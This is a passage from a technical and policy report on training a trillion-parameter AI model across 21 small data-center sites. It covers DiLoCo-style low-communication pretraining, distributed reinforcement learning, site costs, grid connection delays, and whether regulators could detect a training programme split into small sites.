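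Some other results make the example look easier. DiLoCo works well with larger batches, which reduce the number of exchanges the sites need. In the joint fit by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of replicas. The best learning rate for the outer optimizer depends on M and H but hardly on the model's size, so a builder can find it with small models.

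Long training seems to help as well. The example's trillion-parameter model would see about 800 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 in the main scaling study. Decoupled DiLoCo reports training a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, or 650 per parameter. With eight learners, the model scored 64.9 on text tests and 52.1 on image tests, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 for data parallelism. With only 26 billion tokens, the same method scored slightly lower than data parallelism on both. This suggests the factor of 1.8 may be too pessimistic for a long run.

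However, in the same team's shorter runs without simulated failures, the score on image tests fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with sixteen, while the text score barely changed. One cause is that different learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when the synchronizer averages them. The average of M such updates is about 1/√M as long as a single one, or 22% for 21 sites. The team reduced this problem by averaging the updates' lengths and directions separately. With sixteen learners, doing this for most of the model raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce the remaining difference from eight learners.

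A builder could also use fewer replicas than sites, since nearby sites connected by fast fiber can train one replica together. If the 21 sites formed four such groups with slow links between them, M would be 4 instead of 21. Most of the long-distance savings would remain, and the loss of learning would be closer to the 6% measured at 10 billion parameters.

### Why thousands of small sites are harder

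Discussions of low-communication training are often about volunteers or small companies connected over the internet. Training a model that way is much harder than training one at 21 large sites, even with the same total computing.

Training takes more computing as the number of replicas grows. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computing as a single data center to train an equally good model. It extrapolated this from a factor of 1.5 for eight replicas, and calls the extrapolation naive.

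Every replica must also fit in the memory of the machines that train it. DiLoCo with AdamW stores five numbers for each parameter, compared with three for data parallelism. At 4 bytes per number, the trillion-parameter model needs about 20 terabytes at each site. That is only about 1.1 gigabytes for each of the 18,000 chips at a 49 MW site, but no home computer could hold a replica. Small participants would have to divide the model among themselves and exchange intermediate results much more often than DiLoCo exchanges updates. Pluralis Research, a startup, has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way by compressing those results up to 100-fold.

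Slow home connections are another obstacle. Epoch AI gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending an update for the trillion-parameter model would take about 18 hours even at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 40 seconds on the example's 100 Gbps link.

In an open network, strangers may also send faulty or dishonest updates, and machines may disconnect without warning. Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome these problems, but a single builder with its own staff and identical racks mostly avoids them.

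### What developers have trained this way

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. It used DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit updates on up to 112 H100 chips in 14 groups. According to Epoch AI, the groups trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7 minutes, so communication took about 16% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo could have overlapped much of this communication with training.

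The quality of these early models was hard to judge. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that they did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size, but that their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained around the same time with a similar amount of computing.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026, the paper described it as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. A validator scored participants' updates by testing whether they improved the model on small samples of data, and a blockchain coordinated the network.

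The run used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo, with 30 local steps between exchanges. Each participant divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, so the update is about 146 times smaller than a full update at 32 bits per value. Each participant also keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update. This technique, called error feedback, probably explains why 2-bit values worked here when simple 2-bit rounding failed in Decoupled DiLoCo.

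SparseLoCo would not make the 1 GW programme's traffic 146 times smaller, though, because every participant downloads all the others' updates separately instead of receiving one combined total. For the trillion-parameter model, each site would send about 0.22 terabits but receive 20 such updates, or 4.4 terabits. The 4-bit ring exchange carries about 4 terabits over each link in each direction. SparseLoCo mainly helps participants whose upload speed is much lower than their download speed.

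Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. The other two models were trained in conventional clusters on more tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and better data since then could easily hide any learning lost by training over the internet. The results show that a 72-billion-parameter run over the internet can produce a respectable model, but not how much computing the method wasted.

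The next table compares these runs with a frontier model and with a single 49 MW site from the example. Except for INTELLECT-1 and Grok 4, the FLOP figures use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The startup Nous Research trained its Consilience model with a different method, which sends compressed updates at every step.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time at one 49 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
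| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 37 minutes |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5 hours |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 months |

### The distance to frontier training

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. The computing used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs used about 3,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B by March 2026, when its developers described it.

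Epoch AI is optimistic about the technical side. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections, and therefore a training run with 64 times as much computing. Overlapping communication with training could double the model's size again and quadruple the computing. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still only a thirtieth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI expects further techniques to extend the limit, but notes that developers have not tested many of them at scale or in combination, and that some will probably fail.

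Epoch AI thinks the supply of computing is the bigger obstacle for open networks. It found that their training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, fast enough to catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years if both trends continued. To test whether this was plausible, it looked at the size of other networks of volunteers and independent operators. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. Equipment worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that open networks probably will not reach the frontier this decade.

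In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs, including Consilience, used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it does not show that the 20-fold growth is continuing.

This obstacle does not apply to the 1 GW programme, because a builder with 378,000 chips does not need to recruit computing from strangers. But the builder cannot be sure that the learning results hold for much larger models. Charles and colleagues' direct comparisons with data parallelism stop at 10 billion parameters and four replicas, and the Decoupled DiLoCo team's stop at 9 billion parameters and eight learners, while the example has a trillion parameters and 21 sites. The Decoupled DiLoCo team also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism in pretraining and did not recover in later training. If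 a similar loss meant that a 100-day run at 1 GW used 1.4 times as much computing as data parallelism would need to learn the same amount, nearly 30 days of computing would be wasted. That risk gives the builder a strong reason to pay for faster fiber where it is available.

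## Work that needs little communication between sites

Pretraining needs frequent communication between sites because they are all updating the same model at once. Developers also use their chips for reinforcement learning, generating training data, smaller experiments and serving users, and most of this work runs well over ordinary connections. A builder could keep the pretraining run on the sites with fast fiber and put much of the rest elsewhere.

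### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Two groups of machines share the work. The trainer updates the weights, another name for the model's parameters, while inference machines run the model to produce attempts, known as rollouts. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using inference machines that outside contributors connected over the internet. A round went as follows:

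1. The trainer sent its latest weights to the inference machines.
2. The inference machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems.
3. A program gave each answer a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, with a small penalty for missing a target length.
4. The inference machines returned the answers and scores.
5. The trainer compared each answer with the others to the same problem and changed the weights to make the better ones more likely.

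The inference machines never needed to exchange data with each other and returned little. Even if all 4,096 answers had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, they would have totaled roughly half a gigabyte at 4 bytes per token. The weights took up 62 gigabytes, so sending them out was the main demand on the network.

In the simplest form of RL, the trainer waits for the attempts, and the inference machines then wait for the trainer. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other developers, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this leaves half the capacity idle. Asynchronous RL keeps both groups busy by letting the inference machines continue with their current weights while the trainer computes an update and the new weights are transferred. The transfer therefore need not delay either group, but some attempts come from an outdated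 version of the model.

### Sending the weights to every site

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 8 terabits at 8 bits per parameter, so sending it to another site over a 100 Gbps link takes 80 seconds.

If the trainer had only one such link and sent 20 separate copies, the last site would wait about 27 minutes. Relays avoid this delay. Prime Intellect cut each copy into pieces and passed them through intermediate servers, which could forward the first pieces before the rest arrived. If the 21 sites in the 1 GW example relayed pieces around their ring in the same way, they would all have the new weights in just over 80 seconds.

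An 80-second transfer is short compared with the time between updates in the closest published case. Cursor, which makes programming software, used RL to train Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Dzhulgakov, whose company ran the inference, says each training step took 5 to 15 minutes, so the transfer would take up 9% to 27% of a step. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer took 21 to 22 minutes per round. Smaller models can update much faster, though. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 seconds for a training step with an 8-billion-parameter model. A builder with 378,000 chips might also finish a large model's step sooner than Cursor, which has tens of thousands.

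Cursor reduced the transfer by sending only the weights that had changed. Each RL step changes very few weights, which *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes to rounding. The trainer stores each weight at 32 bits, but the model runs on a copy rounded to 16 bits (BF16). A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in the rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, while a typical RL update is about 0.000003, so about 26 updates in the same direction would have to accumulate in the 32-bit version before the rounded copy changed. A typical pretraining update is around 0.0001, large enough to change the rounded copy immediately, so sending only the changed weights would save little in pretraining.

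Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues measured similar results, including 98% for a model with 72 billion parameters. The receiving site can reconstruct the rounded model exactly, so the method loses no accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between transfers, Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that keeping the chips busy 90% of the time would require a 0.2 Gbps link, compared with 20 Gbps if full copies were sent. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports about 100 times less communication.

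Reported update sizes vary more for trillion-parameter models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives "a handful of gigabytes", whereas Dzhulgakov says an update might be 20 times smaller than the full model, or about 50 gigabytes. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average of 22 gigabytes in a sample setup, where sending updates with an occasional full copy cut traffic over 50 steps by about 94%. These differences matter little in the 1 GW example, because even 50 gigabytes would take only 4 seconds to send at 100 Gbps, or 40 seconds on a 10 Gbps business connection.

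The sites do not need a direct connection to the trainer either. Cursor uploaded the changes to commercial cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them separately. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a similar arrangement for users of its training software. *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*, from the inference provider Baseten, claims that updates to leading open models reach clusters around the world in under 40 seconds and interrupt the clusters' work for 6 seconds. Baseten and Fireworks AI both sell this service, but their claims are plausible given the size of the updates.

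### The penalty for outdated weights

An RL update is most reliable when the attempts reflect how the current model behaves. If an older version produced them, the update may adjust choices that the current model rarely makes. Training algorithms limit this problem by capping how much a single attempt can change the model.

Most developers tolerate a delay of a few steps. Epoch AI gives 2 to 5 steps as a common range, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum of 8. Before training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to 4 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its scores rose as fast as they did without a delay. That result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. Ruan and colleagues argue that delays of several steps compromise quality, and they limit their own system to one step.

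INTELLECT-2 ran two steps behind because its connections were slow. Sending the weights took 14 minutes on average, and in the main run another 29 minutes passed before the trainer had enough checked answers. The total of 43 minutes is about as long as two steps, which took 21 minutes each.

With 100 Gbps links, distance would add much less delay. A full copy of the trillion-parameter model would arrive within one of Cursor's steps, and the changes alone within seconds. Some delay would remain even in a single building, because one attempt at a long programming task can take 5 to 10 minutes or more, and the trainer may produce new weights in the meantime. Cursor's inference machines switch to the new weights partway through an attempt, so at least the later part comes from a more recent model. Dzhulgakov estimates that asynchronous training loses "a few percent", much less than it gains by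 keeping the chips busy.

### Results from distributed runs

The table compares the three systems. The transfer time for AuroraRL is calculated from the size of its updates.

| | INTELLECT-2 | AuroraRL | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 8 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Inference machines | Over 800 nodes | Up to four regions | Clusters in the US and Europe |
| Data sent per update | 62 GB | 0.2 GB | A few GB to about 50 GB |
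| Transfer time | 14 minutes at 0.6 Gbps | 2 seconds at 1 Gbps | A few minutes at most |
| Time between updates | 21–22 minutes | About 45 seconds | 5–15 minutes |
| Loss compared with one site | Not measured | Under 9% | Not published |

Ruan and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much distance slows training. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters over links of 1 to 10 Gbps between North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single data center. The 1 GW example would have much faster links but also a much larger model.

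INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence that splitting the work between sites loses nothing. Its trainer was rarely idle, but Prime Intellect did not repeat the run in one data center for comparison. The finished model scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition, up from 76.6 for the model it started from, but was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the starting model having already had extensive RL. The company later trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

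Composer 2 is more relevant to a commercial builder. Federico Cassano, who led the research at Cursor, says large clusters are hard to find, so the company kept the trainer in one cluster and spread the inference over smaller ones. It also borrowed chips from its public service when few customers were using them. Several inference services failed during the run, some completely, without stopping the trainer. In a programme with many sites, training would therefore continue with fewer attempts if an inference site failed, but would stop if the trainer failed.

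### Synthetic data, experiments and serving

Synthetic-data generation needs less communication than RL because the model that generates the data can stay the same for weeks. Each site receives one copy of the model, generates text and sends back the useful part. The trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, and a single GB200 rack has more than 13 terabytes of chip memory, so even racks within a site can work separately.

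Developers also test new methods in many smaller training runs before using them in a large one. A run that fits inside one site needs only its data and code from outside. One of the example's 49 MW sites could run a sizeable experiment, with 1% of the computing used for Grok 4, in about two days. Twenty-one teams could run such experiments at the same time without any exchange between sites. However, an experiment that needed several hundred megawatts would face the same problems as pretraining.

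Serving users can be split across sites just as easily, since each request needs only one copy of the model. Moving the machines closer to users has little benefit. Epoch AI estimates that it would save at most about 25 ms, while users often wait seconds for the first word of an answer.

### How much of the load could be spread

Even within RL, experts disagree about how much of the work is inference. In INTELLECT-2, the inference machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or 82% of the total. One reason is that a problem provides no training signal when all its answers get the same score, so Prime Intellect discarded those answers and generated more. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share to rise as models attempt harder tasks and succeed less often.

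Cassano says it is a myth that RL needs far more inference than training, and he blames the myth on inefficient open-source software. Learning from an attempt takes about three times as much computation as generating it. If machines were perfectly efficient and every attempt were useful, inference would need one chip for every three in the trainer, or 25% of the total. Epoch AI points out that memory speed limits text generation, so inference takes a larger share of chip time than of computation. Inference's share of the chips in a large run is probably above 25%, by an amount that depends on the tasks and the software.

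If the whole 1,029 MW programme ran RL and power followed the same proportions, the trainer would need 4 sites and inference 17 at INTELLECT-2's ratio. At Cassano's ratio, the trainer would need 16 sites, leaving 5 for inference.

A trainer split across several sites still has to combine gradients, though less often than in pretraining. With one update every 5 to 15 minutes, a 1.6 Tbps link could exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 10 seconds, adding 1–3% to each step. Slower links may also work. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo to RL and sent only the changes large enough to affect the rounded model. In mathematics tests on four models, their method performed as well as ordinary DiLoCo while sending far less data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each exchange shrank from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes. Nobody has published a comparable test at a trillion parameters, and Cassano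 says Cursor could not have spread its trainer around the world.

For a developer's load as a whole, the division between pretraining and everything else matters more than the ratio within RL. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a future 10 GW cluster to go to synthetic data and RL rollouts, but gives no percentages. Two invented cases show how sensitive the answer is:

- If pretraining, RL, experiments and serving each took a quarter of the computing, the developer could spread 56–70% of the load over small sites with little penalty.
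- If pretraining took half and the other three shared the rest equally, the proportion would fall to 38–47%.

The ranges come from the two estimates of inference in RL. Both cases assume that every experiment fits inside one site. A developer that mainly serves users could spread nearly all of its computing load across several sites.

Pretraining and the RL trainer benefit most from a single large site, or from several sites connected by good fiber. A large site also leaves more room for future methods. Epoch AI points out that a method designed for distant sites will also run at a single site, but one that needs constant communication may not run across several.

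## What many small sites cost and why ordinary builders use them

A builder who chooses 21 sites of 49 MW instead of one campus needs 21 grid connections, 21 sets of permits and guards at every site. In return, some of the sites may get power years before the campus would. The duplicated equipment and staff cost little compared with the chips, so the choice depends mostly on how soon each option can get power.

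### Costs that depend on total megawatts

Epoch AI takes its building costs from a 2025 guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Developing one megawatt of IT capacity costs $9.3 million in San Antonio, $15 million in Reno and $11.7 million on average across 19 markets. A 49 MW site has about 36 MW of IT equipment, so it costs about $425 million at the average price, before chips. All 21 sites cost about $8.9 billion, as would a single campus of the same total size at the same price per megawatt. The racks add $15.8 billion in either case.

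The same 1,029 MW would cost $7.1 billion at San Antonio's price and $11.4 billion at Reno's. A campus can go in the cheapest market that has enough power, but a builder who needs 21 sites and takes capacity wherever utilities have it will probably pay closer to the average, which is $1.8 billion more than in San Antonio.

Each small site costs about $1.2 billion, including its racks. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that only a handful of companies can afford a training programme even when it is divided among many facilities.

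### Costs that depend on the number of sites

According to RMI, loads above about 20 MW typically connect to the transmission system, and the customer usually pays the full cost of its own connection. That includes transformers, circuit breakers, protective equipment and sometimes a new substation or a dedicated line. Each of the 21 sites needs its own connection. But a gigawatt load in one place is more likely to overload lines elsewhere on the grid, and the customer may have to pay for some of the upgrades needed to prevent that.

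Small sites also need more spare capacity. If each site must keep full power when one transformer fails, it needs two transformers of about 50 MW each. The programme then needs 42, with a combined capacity of 2,100 MW. A campus with 100 MW transformers needs 11 to carry the load and one spare, or 1,200 MW in total. The difference is smaller for backup generators and cooling, because each building on a large campus normally has its own spare units.

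Transformers have been hard to get. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report by a presidential advisory council that put delivery times at two to five years, up from less than one year in 2020, and the price increase at 80%. A federal power agency reported waits of up to five and a half years for high-voltage circuit breakers. A builder who orders 42 transformers instead of 12 is more likely to have at least one arrive late, but a late transformer affects only one site, and that site could start without its spare.

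Spare parts follow a similar pattern. A site that averages four failures of some part between deliveries needs about eight in stock to be reasonably safe, so 21 sites need 168. One central store serving all 21 sites would need only about 102 to cover an average of 84 failures, because higher-than-average failures at some sites are partly offset by lower-than-average failures at others. Neighboring sites on the 2,000 km ring are about 95 km apart, so a shared depot could eliminate some of the extra stock.

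Guarding 21 sites takes more fence and guards than guarding one campus. If the plots are square and their total area equals the campus's, their fences are about 4.6 (√21) times as long in total. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers, so four posts at every site would require about 350 people. Assuming $100,000 per guard, they would cost $35 million a year, though the campus would need some of them anyway.

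The cost of permits is harder to estimate. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes community support as the first condition for building a data center, followed by state and local decisions on zoning, siting and permits. The builder has to meet these conditions 21 times, under different rules. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, describes developers as facing a more fractured landscape than ever, which is worse for a builder dealing with 21 utilities than for one dealing with a single utility.

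| Item | One 1,029 MW campus | 21 sites of 49 MW | Cost depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, at the average price | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion | Megawatts and local prices |
| Racks | $15.8 billion | $15.8 billion | Megawatts |
| Land | One large plot | 21 plots, each with its own access road and electrical yard | Megawatts, with some extra per site |
| Grid connections | One or a few large ones | At least 21 | Sites, distance to the grid and megawatts |
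| Transformers in the example | 12 of 100 MW | 42 of 50 MW | Megawatts and spares per site |
| Cooling and backup power | Spares for each building | Spares for each site | Mostly megawatts |
| Stock of one spare part | 102 | 168 | Expected failures and number of stores |
| Staff and security | One shared team and perimeter | 21 teams, 4.6 times the fence | Sites |
| Permits and service contracts | One main set | 21 sets | Sites |

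Duplicating equipment, land and legal work at each site would add little to the budget. Even at a generous $50 million extra per site, the total would be $1.05 billion, or about 4% of the roughly $25 billion for buildings and racks. The fiber between the sites adds well under 1% for a trillion-parameter model.

A delay could easily cost more than the extra $1.05 billion for small sites. If the racks lost their value evenly over five years, each month in storage would cost the builder about $260 million. The small sites would therefore make up their extra cost if they brought power to the whole programme four months sooner.

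### Whether small requests connect sooner

Epoch AI writes that grid requests above 200 MW take over 55 months. The figure appears to come from an annual study of power plants, which supply electricity instead of using it. In the latest edition, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, report these medians:

| Size of power plant | From request to signed agreement | From request to operation |
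|---|---|---|
| Under 5 MW | 12 months | 18 months |
| 5 to under 20 MW | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100 to under 200 MW | About 30 months | 49 months |
| 200 MW or more | About 30 months | 56 months |

The 56 months in the last column include construction, so utilities do not spend all that time processing a request. Plants waited about 30 months for an agreement in every size group from 20–50 MW to above 200 MW. Rand and colleagues note that 20 MW is the boundary between FERC's procedures for small and large generators. Under such rules, a builder who went from 1,000 MW to 49 MW would still have faced the slower procedures for large generators.

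Large loads could show a similar break at 50 or 75 MW, thresholds that several operators use or propose, but published waiting times for data centers are not broken down by size. *As Data Centers Grow, So Do Energy and Economic Concerns* (Lovely, 2026) cites a national average wait of four years from a report by the property firm JLL, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* reports waits of up to seven years in some regions.

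Whether a small connection is faster therefore depends on what the utility has to build. The Belfer Center estimates that high-voltage transmission upgrades take 7 to 10 years. A 49 MW site avoids that wait if a nearby line has enough spare capacity, which is rarely the case for a gigawatt campus. EPRI's *Utility Experiences and Trends Regarding Data Centers* (2024), a survey of 25 utilities by the power industry's research institute, reports that larger requests could have longer lead times because of transmission upgrades and equipment shortages. But a small site on a congested line may also need an upgrade.

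### When some of the sites are late

Twenty-one requests also give the builder 21 chances of a delay. Suppose each site has an 80% chance of being ready on the planned date and the sites do not affect one another:

- The expected number of ready sites is 21 × 0.8 = 16.8, or about 17.
- The chance that all 21 are ready is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9%.
- The chance that at least 14 are ready, enough for 686 MW, is about 96%.

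A plan that needs every site to be ready on the same day will almost certainly fail. But training can start without the late sites, because the coordinator can divide each batch among those that are ready. Seventeen of the 21 sites have 81% of the planned computing capacity, so a 100-day run would take them about 124 days, ignoring communication. If the other four joined after 50 days and copied the current model from a neighboring site, the run would take about 110 days. The fiber has to pass through or around the unfinished sites from the start, and the trainer must adjust its batches as capacity changes.

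A single campus with an 80% chance of being ready on the planned date has the same expected capacity on that date as the small sites, about 823 MW, but a 20% chance of having none. In practice the difference is smaller, because large campuses usually open in stages and a shortage of transformers or chips could delay many small sites at once.

The 80% is an assumption and may be optimistic. Rand and colleagues found that 49% of the agreements power plant developers signed between 2000 and 2021 had led to operating plants by the end of 2024, and that developers had withdrawn 36%. Power plant projects fail for their own reasons, including financing and electricity sales, so the rate may not apply to data centers. If each site had a 50% chance of success, the builder could expect only 10 or 11 of them.

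A cautious builder would file extra requests. If each request has an 80% chance of yielding a ready site, 29 requests give about an 89% chance that at least 21 sites are ready. The builder might then cancel the surplus, adding to the speculative requests that already trouble grid planners.

### Reasons to build small or scattered sites

Spare capacity is the main attraction. A grid has to meet its highest demand of the year, so much of its equipment is underused the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues estimated how much constant new load could fit into 22 regional systems that serve 95% of US peak demand, if the new customers cut their use when the system was close to its limit:

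| Energy the new load gives up each year | Room for new load | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. The cuts would be spread over more hours than that, because customers could keep at least half the new load running during nearly 90% of the affected hours. If customers gave up 0.5%, PJM's region alone would have room for 18 GW of new load.

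These totals cover generation but not transmission limits, so a system with 18 GW to spare may have no single place where the lines can deliver another gigawatt. That favors scattered sites, each small enough for the lines around it. Multi-site training also makes power cuts easier to manage, since the coordinator can give a throttled site less data for a few hours instead of making the others wait.

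However, a large site can be flexible too. *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a study using a utility's real transmission data, finds that a flexible 500 MW data center could connect three to five years sooner. A builder who mainly wants speed might therefore do better to offer flexibility than to split the load, at least where utilities allow it. According to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, flexible service is not available everywhere and the industry does not understand it well.

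Utilities have their own reasons to prefer smaller customers. According to Epoch AI, they worry about building lines for an AI company that later needs less power or goes bankrupt. A utility could find new customers for 49 MW much more easily than for a gigawatt.

Smaller requests can also tie up less money. Under the March draft of the Texas rules, a 1,029 MW campus would have owed a deposit of about $51 million, plus a study fee that Latitude Media put at $100,000 to $300,000. A 49 MW site would have owed neither. Google and the developer Lancium were among those that objected to the draft, and they proposed capping the non-refundable part of the deposit at $6.5 million. Evidently, companies that aren't trying to hide anything also care about these payments.

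The saving disappears where thresholds are low or charges rise steadily with size. Dominion Energy in Virginia asks for $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. If all 21 sites were in its territory and its terms applied to each, they would need the same $1.5 billion as the campus. A tariff like AEP Ohio's could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data center, according to an estimate by the research firm Enverus reported in Utility Dive. AEP Ohio's tariff starts at 25 MW, so it would cover a 49 MW site. A Senate bill released in September 2026 would go further by extending its ratepayer protections to data centers with 20 MW or more in total, including separate sites under common ownership or control.

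Some builders want to be close to their users. The American Public Power Association reported that in February 2026 EPRI announced a project with NVIDIA, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners to study sites of 5 to 20 MW at or near substations with spare capacity. The sites would run trained models for customers in fields such as logistics, health care and finance. Distance adds little delay for a chatbot, so being close matters mainly for services that need almost immediate answers. EPRI also presents the project as a way to use idle equipment and relieve congested transmission lines.

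### What builders are choosing in 2026

Most of the new capacity is in large projects. Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* reports that the utilities' trade association counted more than 80 large-load projects, totaling 39 GW, in a 2026 filing to FERC. The average is a little under 490 MW, about ten times the size of a site in the example, although the total includes some factories. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports that large-load requests have increased steeply in number and size in regions including PJM, Texas and New York.

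EPRI's 2024 survey of utilities already showed a move toward larger sites. Most of the data centers they served were under 100 MW and none exceeded 500 MW, but 60% of the utilities had requests for at least 500 MW and 48% had requests for at least 1,000 MW. The survey did not record how many requests there were of each size, so small requests may still have been more numerous.

EPRI's small-site project planned at least five pilot sites by the end of 2026, according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *AI inference moves closer to the grid*. Five sites of 20 MW would total 100 MW, about a quarter of one percent of the 39 GW in the utilities' count. The pilot sites are meant to run models for users, not to train them.

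Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt because training is simpler at one site. Above 10 GW, it expects them to combine several sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. By that standard, a 1 GW training programme split into 49 MW pieces would be unusual.

### A small request as a sign of concealment

A utility that receives one of the 21 requests sees only a customer asking for 49 MW, an ordinary size for a data center that serves a city, rents space to businesses or runs small experiments. Even if the utility knows the site is for AI, the customer may have chosen that size simply because it was the capacity available.

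A small request alone is very weak evidence of concealment. A request just under 50 MW is slightly stronger evidence, because it suggests that the applicant knows about the threshold. But avoiding a long study or a large deposit is reason enough to stay below it, and some sites will be that size by chance.

The evidence of concealment would be stronger if an inspector already knew that the sites were training one model and that the builder had turned down a suitable campus. Epoch AI says very small data centers offer little advantage for a large training run "except perhaps for concealing them", but it is discussing runs split among more than 1,000 sites. A builder using 21 sites could still have chosen them only to get power sooner.

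## Whether combining filings would expose a divided programme

A utility with one 49 MW request on file cannot tell whether the site belongs to a larger programme, but an inspector who could read all 21 requests together might notice what they have in common. The inspector would first have to collect small requests from many utilities and put them in one format. They would then have to identify each applicant's owner, group the requests that look related and decide which groups to investigate. Texas did part of this work in the autumn of 2026 for its own reasons and ran into several of the difficulties involved.

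### Collecting the requests

The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, and no single office receives all their connection requests. Even in Texas, where one operator, ERCOT, runs most of the grid, each transmission company takes requests through its own process. According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), the company then notifies ERCOT of the request, and ERCOT gives each large load an identification number. This process does not apply below 75 MW, so a 49 MW site gets no number. The public sees only a monthly chart that groups the large projects into five stages, from requests without a finished study to sites already drawing power. In November 2025, sites already drawing power made up about 2% of the megawatts in the process, so anyone who combined the requests would mostly see planned load.

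ERCOT's information on smaller loads was out of date when the state needed it. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reports that ERCOT had to ask utilities for new figures on medium-sized loads. ERCOT's April snapshot listed about 157 facilities with a total demand of almost 8,800 MW.

Federal statistics do not yet fill the gap. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) started pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center. A company with 21 sites could therefore participate fully while describing only one. Participation is also voluntary. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reports that the agency plans a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were due to end by September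 30.

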